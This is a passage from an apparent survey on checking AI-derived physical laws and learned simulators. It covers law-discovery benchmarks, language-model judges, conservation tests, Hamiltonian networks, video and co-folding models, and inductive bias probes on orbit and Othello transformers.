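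NewtonBench gives the model the relevant variables, which helps it a lot, as *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) withhold that information. They simulate 22 worlds with strange physics, such as invisible particles, extra dimensions or forces that reverse over time. The model releases test particles, observes noisy tracks of their motion, then submits a program that predicts motion and a written explanation. To pass a world, it needs a prediction error below 10% of the variance in the particles' tracks and an explanation score of at least 0.9 out of 1.

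| Model | Explanation score | Normalized prediction error | Worlds passed in one try | In five tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 22% | 36% |

GPT-5.5 predicted the motion about five times more accurately but passed fewer worlds. Wiemann and colleagues think it tends to settle on a law early and then refine the constants. Yu and colleagues later saw a similar gap between prediction and explanation when they tested their own software on these worlds. It cut the prediction error of Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash from 0.121 to 0.012, but the explanation score fell slightly, from 0.54 to 0.51. The share of worlds passed within three tries still doubled, to 36%.

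Most of the failures were in worlds with something hidden. In one of them, the force changed over time, but a model missed this because it had measured at too few moments to distinguish that law from one without the change.

Tests that use altered worlds also need a control with ordinary physics, because otherwise a model that always reports strange physics could appear to detect the changes. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes one such control alongside scenes that each change a law.

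### Real data and parallel worlds

A model can't recall the answer to a problem in invented physics, but such problems lack the messiness of real measurements. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent recall without losing that messiness. Their benchmark, SciLaws-Bench, has 118 problems from six disciplines, drawn from 381 papers and about 8 million data points. Each problem comes in two versions, and fourteen language models attempted both.

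In the "real" version, the model gets actual scientific data and proposes a formula, which receives two scores. The fit score compares the formula's error on held-out data with that of the best published formula. A tie earns 0.5, half the published formula's error earns 0.75, and a perfect prediction earns 1. The validity score is the share of items the formula satisfies on a checklist drawn from the scientific literature. An item might require that the output never go negative, or that it depend on a certain variable. A formula that contains a lookup table or many extra constants gets zero for validity.

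The "parallel" version has a right answer. Huang and colleagues used language models to add a plausible new term to a published formula, fitted the resulting formula to the real data and built a simulator around this hidden law. The simulator adds noise modelled on the real measurements, reduced where necessary so that the hidden law accounts for at least about 90% of the variation. The model being tested starts with no data and can run up to ten batches of experiments. Recovering the published formula scores 0.5, adding most of the new terms scores 0.75, and recovering the full hidden law scores 1.

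| Model | Fit (%) | Validity (%) | Hidden structure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51.3 | 82.9 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 80.8 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.1 | 80.9 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6 | 56.0 | 33.5 |

GPT-6's 72% on hidden structure is an average grade, and a formula that was already in print can receive half marks. GPT-6 recovered the complete hidden law in 42% of the problems, which is still a large advance over GPT-4o-mini, which recovered none. GPT-6 beat GPT-5.5 by 14 points on hidden structure, while the differences in fit and validity were small enough to be chance. Comparing the two models only on how well their formulas fit real data would have missed most of the improvement.

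**Fit against validity.** Huang and colleagues compared pairs of formulas that different models had submitted for the same problem, to see whether the formula with the better fit was also the more valid one. Over 9,279 pairs, fit and validity agreed 53.6% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Even when the gap in fit was large, they agreed only 66.4% of the time. A tie in validity counts as half an agreement, which pulls the rate toward 50%. Ties are probably common because a problem has only about seven checks, so the true link between fit and validity may be somewhat stronger than 53.6% suggests. It is still far too weak to let an overseer skip the validity check.

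A problem about gold shows that a formula can fit the data well and still be wrong. Gold nuclei absorb neutrons far more readily at certain energies, called resonances, which appear as peaks in the data. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max submitted the best-fitting formula of all the models, with roughly half the error of the best published formula. But it included a second resonance near 47 electronvolts that does not appear in the data. The formula met two of the five checks and broke the rule against smuggled constants, so its validity score was zero.

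The carbon dioxide record from Mauna Loa gives a quieter example. In the parallel version, the hidden law was an exponential rise above a constant level. GPT-5.5 fitted an exponential, fitted a quadratic for comparison, and then submitted the quadratic:

CO₂ = 369.4 + 1.880x + 0.01375x²,

where x is the number of years since 2000. It follows the simulated data from 1958 to 2026 well. Before that it has a minimum in 1932 and climbs again into the past, reaching 543 parts per million in 1800, when the real figure was about 280. An exponential of the hidden form would have levelled off. The judge gave the quadratic 0.25, for getting the trend. On the real data, the same model submitted a different formula that cut the best published one's error by more than half.

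For each problem, Huang and colleagues gave every model the names, units and typical ranges of the variables, but no data, and asked five times for the standard formula. They counted the formula as remembered if at least three answers matched the best published one. All fourteen models remembered the formula in 11 problems, and no model did in 46. GPT-6 remembered the formula in 34% of the problems, less than half its rate on the Feynman equations.

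Memory helped the models recover the published part of the hidden law but hardly helped with the new part. They recovered the published form 92% of the time on problems that every model remembered and 61% of the time on problems that none remembered. They recovered the full hidden law 12% to 13% of the time in either case. The clearest example is the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how light weakens as it passes through a solution. All fourteen models recovered the textbook law, but none found the added term. The audit probably understates how much the models have memorized, because it gave them only a list of variables, and a description of the problem or the data itself might trigger more recall.

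**Choosing the wrong candidate.** The models often found a better formula than the one they submitted. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini attempt every real-data problem 20 times and then pick its own best answer. Going from 5 attempts to 20 raised the best fit among the candidates by 4.5 points and the best validity by 5.3, but the model's picks improved by less than 2 points on either score. In groups of five candidates, 60% of its picks were worse than another candidate on one score and no better on the other. The problem seems smaller in stronger models. Within a single attempt, the average gap in fit between the best formula tried and the one submitted was 0.14 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.03 to 0.04 for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5.

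### Language models as judges

Comparing two formulas by hand is slow, so most of these benchmarks use a language model to judge whether an answer is right. These models can make mistakes. Shojaee and colleagues used GPT-4o, and two of them checked it by independently grading 130 problems. Their grades matched GPT-4o's 94.6% of the time.

Huang and colleagues checked their judges more thoroughly. Five scientists graded 135 items for each of three scores without seeing the judge's verdict or the name of the model. The judges matched the scientists' majority view on 89% of the memory items and 92% of the validity checks. On hidden structure, exact agreement was only 67%, although nearly all the disagreements were by a single grade, and the scientists disagreed with one another about as much. Average scores can still be reliable with errors of this size, but the verdict on a single formula is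 less so. GPT-6's 42% depends on the cutoff between 0.75 and 1, and a one-grade error can move a formula across it.

Claude Opus 4.6 was the only judge of the explanations in DiscoverPhysics, including those from a newer Claude model. Wiemann and colleagues point out that it rated GPT-5.5 above Claude Opus 4.7 when the models had 2, 4 or 8 rounds of experiments, which a judge biased toward its own family would be unlikely to do. They accept that this doesn't rule out bias. A script like the one in *AgenticEvolve* avoids this risk, but it has to rely on fixed rules about what counts as the same formula.

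### When nobody knows the answer

A known-answer test measures a success rate over many problems, but a scientist with a new problem has one formula and needs to know whether it is correct. Even if GPT-6's 42% success rate held on new problems, the scientist could not use it to tell whether this particular formula was correct, and a formula's fit to the data is a poor guide.

The recovery rate also may not carry over to problems whose answer is unknown. Every problem with a planted answer has a formula that can be written down, and the table usually includes every input that matters. A real problem may lack either. The exact period of a pendulum, for example, has no formula in elementary functions, so a program can return a good approximation at best, and "exact recovery" has no meaning. If the table leaves out an input, the program will still return a formula in the remaining columns, but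 that formula can't be the law.

Failure on a known answer is more informative than success. If a program can't recover a planted law from data as sparse and noisy as the real data, there is little reason to trust what it finds in the real data. Success shows that the program can find a law of that kind, but the real law may be of a different kind.

New measurements can rule out a formula even when no one knows the right one. *Model Discovery Agent* scores predictions for experiments that the model did not see, which does not require knowing the correct form. In a SciLaws-Bench problem about how electrons scatter off protons, the training data stop at a squared momentum transfer of 1.83 GeV². GPT-5.4-mini fitted six kinds of formula, all with about the same small error. At 5.85 GeV², where the test data end, the formulas' predictions ranged from 0.09 to 1.02. One decent measurement there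 would eliminate most of them. The validity checklist would not have done so. Eight of the fourteen models scored zero for fit on this problem, and seven of those eight had passed every check.

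## Checking a learned simulator's outputs against physics

A learned simulator offers no formula to read, but an overseer can still check whether its predictions behave as the intended law requires.

### Small errors over many steps

Developers usually train and score a simulator on a single step, but in a rollout, every error carries over into later steps. The average one-step error doesn't measure whether these errors cancel or add up.

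Suppose a pendulum simulator gets the width of the swing wrong by 0.01% at every step. If the errors widen or narrow the swing at random, they mostly cancel, and after 10,000 steps the width is typically off by about 1%. If every error widens the swing, its width grows by a factor of 1.0001^10,000, or about 2.7, even though the one-step error is the same size.

Two networks with similar errors in their predicted rates of change can differ much more in how well they conserve energy. Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe (2026) trained two networks of nearly equal size on the same simulated pendulum, one of them designed to conserve energy (*A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics*). The squared errors in the predicted rates of change differed by a factor of 1.8. After 10,000 steps, or about 16 swings, the ordinary network's energy had drifted 42 times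 as far as the other's.

Ranking simulators by one-step error can give the opposite order from ranking them by rollout error. In *Semigroup Consistency as a Diagnostic for Learned Physics Simulators*, Shikhman (2026) trained small networks on the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow. One version of a network had a lower one-step error than another (0.118 against 0.131) but a higher rollout error (0.967 against 0.764).

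Shikhman proposes a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. If a simulator accepts any time step, one 0.4-second step should give the same result as two 0.2-second steps. The size of the disagreement correlated with rollout error at 0.635, so a large disagreement is a useful warning. Agreement is much weaker evidence, as Shikhman points out, because a consistent model can still solve the wrong equation. A simulator that solved the heat equation exactly, but with twice the correct conductivity, would pass.

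### Quantities that should stay constant

A frictionless pendulum keeps its energy, colliding balls keep their total momentum, and a fluid in a sealed box keeps its mass. An overseer can compute the conserved quantity at every step of a rollout and check whether it changes, without knowing the correct trajectory.

Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues ran this test for a course project at Yale (*Prediction Is Not Physics*, 2026). They trained a diffusion model, a network that generates its answer by gradually removing noise, to predict how three simple systems change from one step to the next. They then compared how much the energy varied within the generated trajectories and within the true ones.

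| System | Mean squared rollout error | Energy spread, true | Energy spread, generated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projectile | 0.0018 | 0.000015 | 0.11 | 7,500 |
| Pendulum | 0.00034 | 0.00000063 | 0.023 | 36,000 |
| Mass on a spring | 0.0064 | 0.0000011 | 0.025 | 23,000 |

The ratios make the model's energy variation look worse than it is. True energy is exactly constant in all three systems, so the "true" spread is only numerical error, and a more precise reference would make the ratios larger even if the model stayed the same. The pendulum's spread of 0.023 is about 0.2% of the range of energies in its training data. However, the trajectories last only 200 steps, or one second, about half a swing, so drift had little time to build up. Bukowski and colleagues also nudged the model at every step towards a constant learned energy, and the energy still varied. They trained each model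 only once, so the exact figures could change with another seed.

A conservation test is fair only if the real system conserves the quantity. A pendulum with friction should lose energy, so a simulator that kept it swinging forever would be wrong. *Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (2026) notes that constant energy is also the wrong standard for simulated molecules when a thermostat or an outside force acts on them.

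### Building conservation into the network

Greydanus and colleagues proposed a way to guarantee conservation in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2019). Their network takes a position q and a momentum p and outputs a single number H, which plays the role of energy. The software then computes the motion from the slopes of H, using Hamilton's equations:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

Along any path that follows these equations, H changes at the rate

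(∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0.

A Hamiltonian network conserves its learned energy function, H, but H may differ from the true energy. A network that learned the small-angle rule for a pendulum would conserve its own H perfectly and still predict the small-angle period at an amplitude of 90°, where the true period is longer.

Researchers disagree about how much the Hamiltonian design helps. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues found in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2022) that Hamiltonian networks conserved the true energy no better than ordinary networks with the same rollout error. In both kinds, the energy error grew steadily with time. They credited most of the Hamiltonian networks' advantage to a simpler feature, that position changes only through velocity. Ordinary networks with that feature did about as well on many of the systems they tested.

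In the pendulum test by Kemunto and colleagues, the Hamiltonian network's energy error levelled off early at about 0.0002, while the ordinary network's kept rising to 0.009. This result is probably compatible with the findings of Gruver and colleagues. If the learned energy H is never off by more than δ, apart from a constant, the true energy can drift by at most 2δ, however long the rollout. Kemunto and colleagues found a largest error of 0.0002 in the small region they checked, which fits the drift they saw. Gruver and colleagues used pendulums with several links or springs, which move through many more states. They point out that small errors in the slopes of H can add up to a large error in H.

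Kemunto and colleagues also simulated planetary orbits, where the Hamiltonian network did much less well. Its energy drifted by 0.042 within about two orbits, which is an eighth of the ordinary network's drift but still roughly a tenth of a typical test orbit's energy. On the pendulum, with only eight training trajectories, the ordinary network had half the Hamiltonian network's squared error, so the built-in physics didn't make up for the lack of data.

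Chemists use a similar design to simulate atoms with machine-learned potentials, which are networks that predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. Many potentials compute the forces from the slope of the energy. Others predict the forces directly, which is faster, but then moving the atoms around a closed loop can create or destroy energy.

Small details of a potential can stop it from conserving energy, even when it derives its forces from an energy. *From Evaluation to Design* (2026) reports one such case. Each atom interacted with a fixed number of nearest neighbours, so the energy jumped whenever one atom replaced another on the list of neighbours. Making the replacement gradual fixed the problem.

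Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, tested 64 potentials with 14 checks of this sort, none of which needs a reference calculation. Some test whether rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged, and others whether the forces match the slope of the energy. All 64 potentials have similarly small reported errors on held-out data, but their overall scores on the checks range from 0.95 down to 0.01, where 1 is perfect. Most of the best models belong to the MACE family, which computes forces from an energy. ORB-v3 comes in two versions, one that computes forces this way and one that predicts them directly. On a check of whether the forces match the energy, the direct version scored 0.21 and the energy-based version 0.82.

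One bad failure can cause a low overall score despite many passes, because Hänseroth and Dreßler multiply the scores together and take a root. PET-OAM-XL scores 0.11 this way and 0.75 as a plain average. The two differ largely because it fails the rotation check. Individual checks can also miss errors. A simulation run forwards and then backwards should return to its start, but the direct-force models pass this test easily because the method that moves the atoms is reversible for any force that depends only on position.

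### A wrong law that conserves everything

Suppose a simulator of planets has learned a pull towards the sun of k/r^1.5 instead of k/r², where r is the distance and k is a constant. The pull points straight at the sun, so it exerts no torque about the sun, and the planet's angular momentum stays constant. Because the pull depends only on distance, it also has a potential energy, −2k/√r for each unit of mass, and the planet's total energy stays constant. Any central force that depends only on distance passes tests for conservation of angular momentum and energy.

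An overseer who knows Newton's law could compute Newton's energy instead, ½v² − k/r, where v is the speed. This test is stronger, but only slightly for nearly circular orbits. If k is 1, the two laws give the same pull at a distance of 1. For an orbit between 0.9 and 1.1, Newton's energy varies by only 0.6% under the wrong law and returns to its starting value on every lap. A test for growing drift, or one that allows a 1% error, would miss this variation.

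The shape of the orbit gives the wrong law away. For a pull of k/rⁿ, the distance obeys

d²r/dt² = L²/r³ − k/rⁿ,

where L is the angular momentum per unit mass. In a circular orbit of radius r₀, the two terms on the right cancel. If something nudges the planet outward by a small distance x, then

d²x/dt² = −(3 − n)(k/r₀ⁿ⁺¹)x.

For n below 3, the planet therefore moves in and out like a weight on a spring. It travels around the sun at an angular speed of √(k/r₀ⁿ⁺¹) and completes √(3 − n) in-and-out cycles per trip around. The planet turns through the apsidal angle, π/√(3 − n), between its nearest and farthest points.

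| Test | k/r² | k/r^1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, computed from the law's own force | Constant | Constant |
| Angular momentum | Constant | Constant |
| Apsidal angle | 180° | 147° |
| Period at 4 times the radius ÷ period at the original radius | 8 | 5.7 |

The nearest point of the orbit stays in the same place under Newton's law but comes 66° early on each orbit under the wrong law, so the orbit traces a rosette and one lap shows the difference. The last row follows from the period of a circular orbit, which grows as r^((n+1)/2). That test needs orbits of different sizes, because tuning k could give the right period at any one radius. The apsidal angle depends only on how the force changes near the orbit, so if it were 180° at every radius, Newton's law would be the only central force that fits, with only the value of k undetermined.

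Hänseroth and Dreßler's results include a real example of the same problem. To check their software, they also scored the Lennard-Jones potential, a simple formula in which atoms attract at a distance and repel up close. It scored 0.99, higher than any of the 64 networks. But Lennard-Jones describes carbon and silicon, two of the ten elements in the test, poorly because it has no term for the angles between bonds. The score shows only that the formula is consistent with itself, which is all these checks measure.

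A conserved quantity may not be the energy. Bukowski and colleagues trained another network to find a quantity that stays constant along each trajectory but differs between trajectories. For the pendulum and the spring, the quantity it found had almost no linear relation to the true energy (R² below 0.001). R² rose above 0.99 only after they gave the network some information about the true energy at the start of each trajectory.

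### Moving balls and swinging lamps

The wide swings that distinguish a pendulum's two laws also have more energy. *Improving Hamiltonian Learning through Local Energy Decomposition* (2026) tested networks at energies above the highest in their training data. Existing methods' rollout errors rose at these energies, while the error of a new Hamiltonian design, which builds the energy from local pieces, stayed low.

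Video generators became a popular subject for such tests after companies began promoting them as simulators of the world. For *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues trained generators from scratch on videos of simple moving balls. For a ball rolling at constant speed, the largest model's average velocity error was 0.012 at speeds and sizes within the training range, close to the 0.010 error from measuring the true videos. Outside that range, the error was 0.427. Training on 3 million videos instead of 30,000 and using a model about 14 times as large didn't reliably reduce the error outside the range.

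The mistakes suggested that the models were copying the nearest training example. Kang and colleagues trained one model only on fast balls, moving in both directions. When it continued a video of a slow ball, the ball sometimes turned around in mid-path, as if the model had matched it to a video of a ball going the other way. In another test, the training videos contained only red balls and blue squares. When given a blue ball, the model turned it into a blue square, and the same kind of change occurred in all 1,400 test cases. A momentum check would catch the reversal but not the change of shape.

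Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, got a much better result with newer models. They took six video generators pretrained on ordinary video and trained them further on 5,206 videos of a ceiling lamp swinging during an earthquake. Then they released the lamp at angles from 10° to 60°, with no earthquake, and timed its swing. A real pendulum's period grows by 7.1% over that range, while the small-angle rule predicts no change. Five of the six models reproduced the growth when given two seconds of a true swing to continue.

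To test whether the models had copied the period from those two seconds, Li and colleagues replaced that footage with a swing that follows the small-angle rule and ends in the same frame. The period the models produced still grew with the angle, almost as much as before.

Starting from a single frame was harder. Only Wan then lengthened the period correctly, in three of four random seeds. Hunyuan, which had the second-lowest position error of the six, left the lamp hanging motionless at 60°. Hunyuan had simulated the swing correctly when given two seconds of motion, so Li and colleagues conclude that it had learned the law but couldn't infer the lamp's state from one frame. A prediction can therefore fail because of a wrong starting state as well as a wrong law. Some of the other models made the lamp swing wider and wider, which an energy test would detect.

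These results contradict Kang and colleagues less directly than they seem to. Only about 1% of the two-second lamp clips used for training included swings beyond 45°, but Kang's models had no examples of the speeds and sizes they failed on. Li and colleagues trained two networks without any earlier video training, and both passed the period test when given two seconds of motion, so the rare wide swings in the data were probably enough to teach the effect. Earlier video training mattered more for lamps outside the training range. When the pendulum's effective length was shorter or longer than any in training, Wan's period changed in the right direction in all 36 trials, while the two networks without that earlier training did so in 14 to 18.

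A video model can therefore do more than copy the nearest training example for this one kind of motion. But *Apple-π* (2026) reports that video models generally do worse when a scene combines several laws, such as a fall followed by a collision, and that their scores drop on real footage.

Li and colleagues also show why the overall error is a poor substitute for testing each effect. They trained a version of Wan on a rocking block as well as on pendulums. Giving it the true preceding frames lowered its position error for the block, but the block still lost less than half as much speed as it should have when it hit the floor. Removing a small part of the same network made its error on the lamp 4.5 times as large, but the period still grew with the angle.

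### Atoms and proteins in unfamiliar conditions

Many machine-learned potentials have been trained mostly on atoms close to their resting positions. *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (2024) tested several on 1,000 compounds, using atomic arrangements taken from simulations at 1,000 kelvin. The predicted forces were too weak in every benchmark. *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models* (2024) describes one remedy, a large dataset with many arrangements far from rest. Models trained only on that dataset showed less of the error, and further training on near-rest structures seemed to bring some of it back.

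A learned potential can also be wrong about whether a crystal is stable, which is a worse error than weak forces. *Local topology hallucinations in universal machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) examined directions in which a potential predicts that a crystal is unstable, meaning that a small push would make the atoms slide away. In 42 of 53 such directions for a MACE potential, the crystal was stable according to a standard quantum-mechanical calculation. Two other potentials did about as badly. These figures cover only the directions where a model predicted instability, so they are not general error rates. Still, MACE potentials did very well on Hänseroth and Dreßler's checks, which can't reveal an energy surface that is smooth and consistent but curves the wrong way.

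Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3, predict the shape of a protein and the position of a small molecule attached to it. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) replaced all 11 amino acids in the protein CDK2 that touch ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They gave the altered protein to four co-folding models and ran a physics simulation to estimate how often the ATP would stay attached.

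| Change to the 11 amino acids | Time attached in the simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | ATP in its usual place |
| All replaced with glycine, the smallest | 42% | ATP still in place |
| All replaced with phenylalanine, which is bulky | 0% | Entirely in the site in two models, and still biased towards it in the others |
| Each replaced with a very different one | 0% | ATP still in the site |

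The glycine test is weak evidence against the models, because the simulation also kept the ATP attached 42% of the time, but the other two tests are much stronger evidence. Masters and colleagues then made all three kinds of change to 285 protein complexes, testing only AlphaFold 3. For each kind of change, AlphaFold 3 kept the small molecule in the same position in more than half of the complexes it had originally predicted correctly.

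The models' inputs are one suspected cause. Most co-folding models look up related proteins and known structures before making a prediction. Changing 11 of a protein's several hundred amino acids probably doesn't change which relatives the search returns, so much of the input stays the same. In nature, proteins related to CDK2 also nearly always have a working ATP binding site, so a model trained on them can do well by recognizing the family without learning which charges and shapes hold ATP in place.

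The models did respond to some changes. Masters and colleagues replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with positively charged groups, which the protein should repel. With the most heavily charged version, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the molecule partly out of the binding site, while the other two models' predictions barely changed.

In another test, Masters and colleagues attached methyl groups to a sugar one at a time to stop it from binding. Chai-1 moved the sugar away after the first group, which they count as the expected response. But in their own simulation, the sugar with one methyl group stayed attached 81% of the time, and adding a second group reduced this to 6%. Chai-1 was therefore probably too sensitive, an error that would have passed for a correct result without the simulation.

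Checking a simulator's physics by changing an input requires a correct answer for the changed case. *Do Better Scores Mean Better Physics?* (2026) changed the inputs to networks that predict airflow around a wing section. The outputs responded, but error measures based on velocity and on the energy of the fluctuations disagreed. The paper acknowledges that its tests don't show whether the responses were physically correct. A new wind-tunnel run or a conventional flow simulation under the changed conditions could settle that, as a run of the parent model can for a climate emulator.

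## Retraining a model on small new tasks to see what it assumes

An overseer can also train a model on a few examples of a new task and look at what it predicts for other cases. Suppose two students each learn the force on a planet at five points of its orbit. A student who knows Newton's law of gravity can work out the force everywhere else, but one who has only memorized the shapes of orbits has to guess.

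Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into a test called the inductive bias probe. They designed it for foundation models, networks that learn from a large body of data so that other people can adapt them to new tasks. A "probe" usually means a small model that reads a quantity from a network's internal activations, but this test doesn't use those activations.

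### How the test works

The tester chooses a state, meaning the facts about an input that would determine every answer if the network had learned the intended law. For a planet and its star, these are the masses, the relative position and the relative velocity. The tester then generates many small datasets whose answers are arbitrary except that they depend only on the state. The tester trains a fresh copy of the network on each dataset and has it predict the answers for inputs that the dataset left out. For comparison, the tester does the same with an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the state directly.

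Many functions of the state fit any small dataset, so the left-out inputs have no single right answer. The test therefore looks at which inputs the copies treat alike. If there are finitely many states and every answer is 0 or 1, two measures capture this. R-IB, for respecting state, is

R-IB = P(same answer, given the same state),

and D-IB, for distinguishing state, is

D-IB = 1 − P(same answer, given different states).

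For example, suppose a counter starts on the first of three squares, and the letters R and L move it right and left. The state is the square where it ends up. R and RLR both end on square 2, while RR and RRLR both end on square 3. There are four ways to give the two squares a 0 or a 1. For each way, we retrain a copy of some network on other sequences and ask it about these four:

| Answer for square 2, square 3 | R | RLR | RR | RRLR |
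|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two pairs of sequences share a state, which makes eight comparisons over the four copies. Six of them agree, so R-IB is 0.75. Four pairs have different states, and 12 of their 16 comparisons agree, so D-IB is 0.25. A perfect network would get an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5, because the two squares have the same answer in half of the datasets. This network always gives RLR the same answer as the sequences that end on square 3, as if it counted the R's and ignored the L.

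It is easy to get a perfect score of 1 on either measure alone. A network that always gives the same answer gets a perfect R-IB, and one that guesses at random gets a perfect D-IB. Vafa and colleagues tested a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) on their own version of the counter game, with five squares. It always predicted a legal next move, but it scored only 0.48 on R-IB (respecting state) and 0.68 on D-IB (distinguishing state).

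Planetary states are continuous, so the orbit test uses distances between answers. For each pair of inputs, the tester measures the distance between the network's two answers, averages it over all the retrained copies, and does the same for the oracle. If the network relies on the state as the oracle does, the two averages match for every pair.

### A transformer that predicts orbits

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions every week or every six months. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet stays where it is.

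They then retrained copies on 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples whose answers were a linear function of the state. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

A more direct version of the test is to retrain the model to predict force. The transformer was retrained on 1% of the true force vectors along the orbits of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. Vafa and colleagues also retrained it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems, and ran symbolic regression on five samples of its predictions. In the resulting formulas, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, and r is the distance between them.

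| Source | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Symbolic regression on the oracle's predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples. The oracle had no built-in physics and made each prediction by combining the forces from the two most similar states in the training data. Symbolic regression can therefore find the law in this setting when the predictions follow it.

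The search probably returned a different formula for each of the five samples because no short formula fits the network's output, so each result was a different bad fit. Vafa and colleagues conclude instead that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That description is generous, because all five samples came from one retrained network, which computes one function, and three of the formulas don't depend on distance at all.

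The transformer has to infer the masses, which the oracle receives, but this difference doesn't explain the transformer's failure. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so the training data contain almost no information about it. But Vafa and colleagues gave the network two force values from every test orbit, and only the distance changes along an orbit. In the solar system test, they scaled each planet's forces to a maximum of 1, which removes the masses. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move. Its formula was m₁/eʳ, which at least falls with distance but is still wrong.

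### Othello and the legal moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board and flipping each other's. A game can be written as a list of up to 60 squares, and the state is the whole board. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on 20 million games. The move each network rated most likely was legal at least 99% of the time.

The transformer scored 0.70 for respecting state (treating equal boards alike) and 0.62 for distinguishing it (telling different boards apart). A transformer with no training on games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had not improved the first score and had lowered the second. In the other four kinds of network, the score for respecting state rose, but the score for distinguishing it also fell.

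One possible explanation is that two different boards can allow exactly the same legal moves, so a network that only has to predict a legal move can treat them as the same board. To test this, Vafa and colleagues split the pairs of different boards into two groups.

| Network | D-IB, same legal moves | D-IB, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Recurrent network (RNN) | 0.52 | 0.80 |
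| Mamba | 0.49 | 0.73 |

The other two networks show the same pattern. When Vafa and colleagues retrained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got discs wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same moves as the right one. The set of legal moves is a lookalike for the board that is sufficient for the training task.

The networks seem to have learned more than the legal moves, since none of the scores in the middle column is near zero. Training on games also helped with new questions about the board. The transformer identified which player has more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for a transformer not trained on games.

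Vafa and colleagues add that networks with better probe scores do better on such questions, but their evidence is weak. The summary score in their main text is R-IB/(1 − D-IB). It ranks the RNN first among the five trained networks, yet the RNN did worst on all three of their board questions. The caption to the results instead gives the score as R-IB/D-IB, which would give a network a higher score for confusing different boards.

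### How much physics to build in

An earlier network had already led researchers to the law of gravity, but they had built Newton's second and third laws into it. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) used 30 years of real positions for 31 bodies, comprising the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. The network computed one interaction for each pair of bodies, which had to act equally and oppositely on the two, as in the third law. It then calculated each body's acceleration as in the second law, dividing the sum of the body's interactions by a number it could adjust, which served as the body's mass.

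Symbolic regression on the interaction the network had learned gave Newton's formula for gravity. The learned masses were off by 9.1% on average, and refitting them with the formula in place of the network cut the error to 1.6%. The worst estimates were for bodies that barely pull on anything else, for the same reason that a light planet's mass can't be worked out from its orbit. The formula also predicted orbits better than the network did.

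Lemos and colleagues write that this was only possible because of the physics they built in. The network only had to learn how the pull between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them. The researchers also knew where to look, because they had designed one component to compute the force. An ordinary transformer has no component designated for this.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked how little help a transformer needs to learn the intended law. They blame the failure of Vafa's transformer partly on the way it receives positions. It sorts each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins and has to learn from data which bins are close together. In the published copy of the transformer, a linear readout of the bins' internal codes recovered the true coordinate with an R² of only 0.86. In a smaller experiment with sine waves, doubling the number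 of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. This explanation can't be complete, because a network that predicts positions with an R² above 0.9999 must represent them accurately somewhere.

Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with plain numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried that and got worse predictions, which Liu and colleagues traced to small errors that built up until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to correct such errors, and it then beat the version with bins.

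The improved network still did not learn Newton's law. It received 100 past positions as input, and its activations encoded the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly. Liu and colleagues call this a Keplerian model, after the astronomer who found that planets move in ellipses. The network encoded the force better than the ellipse only when they limited its input to the last two positions.

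| Past positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

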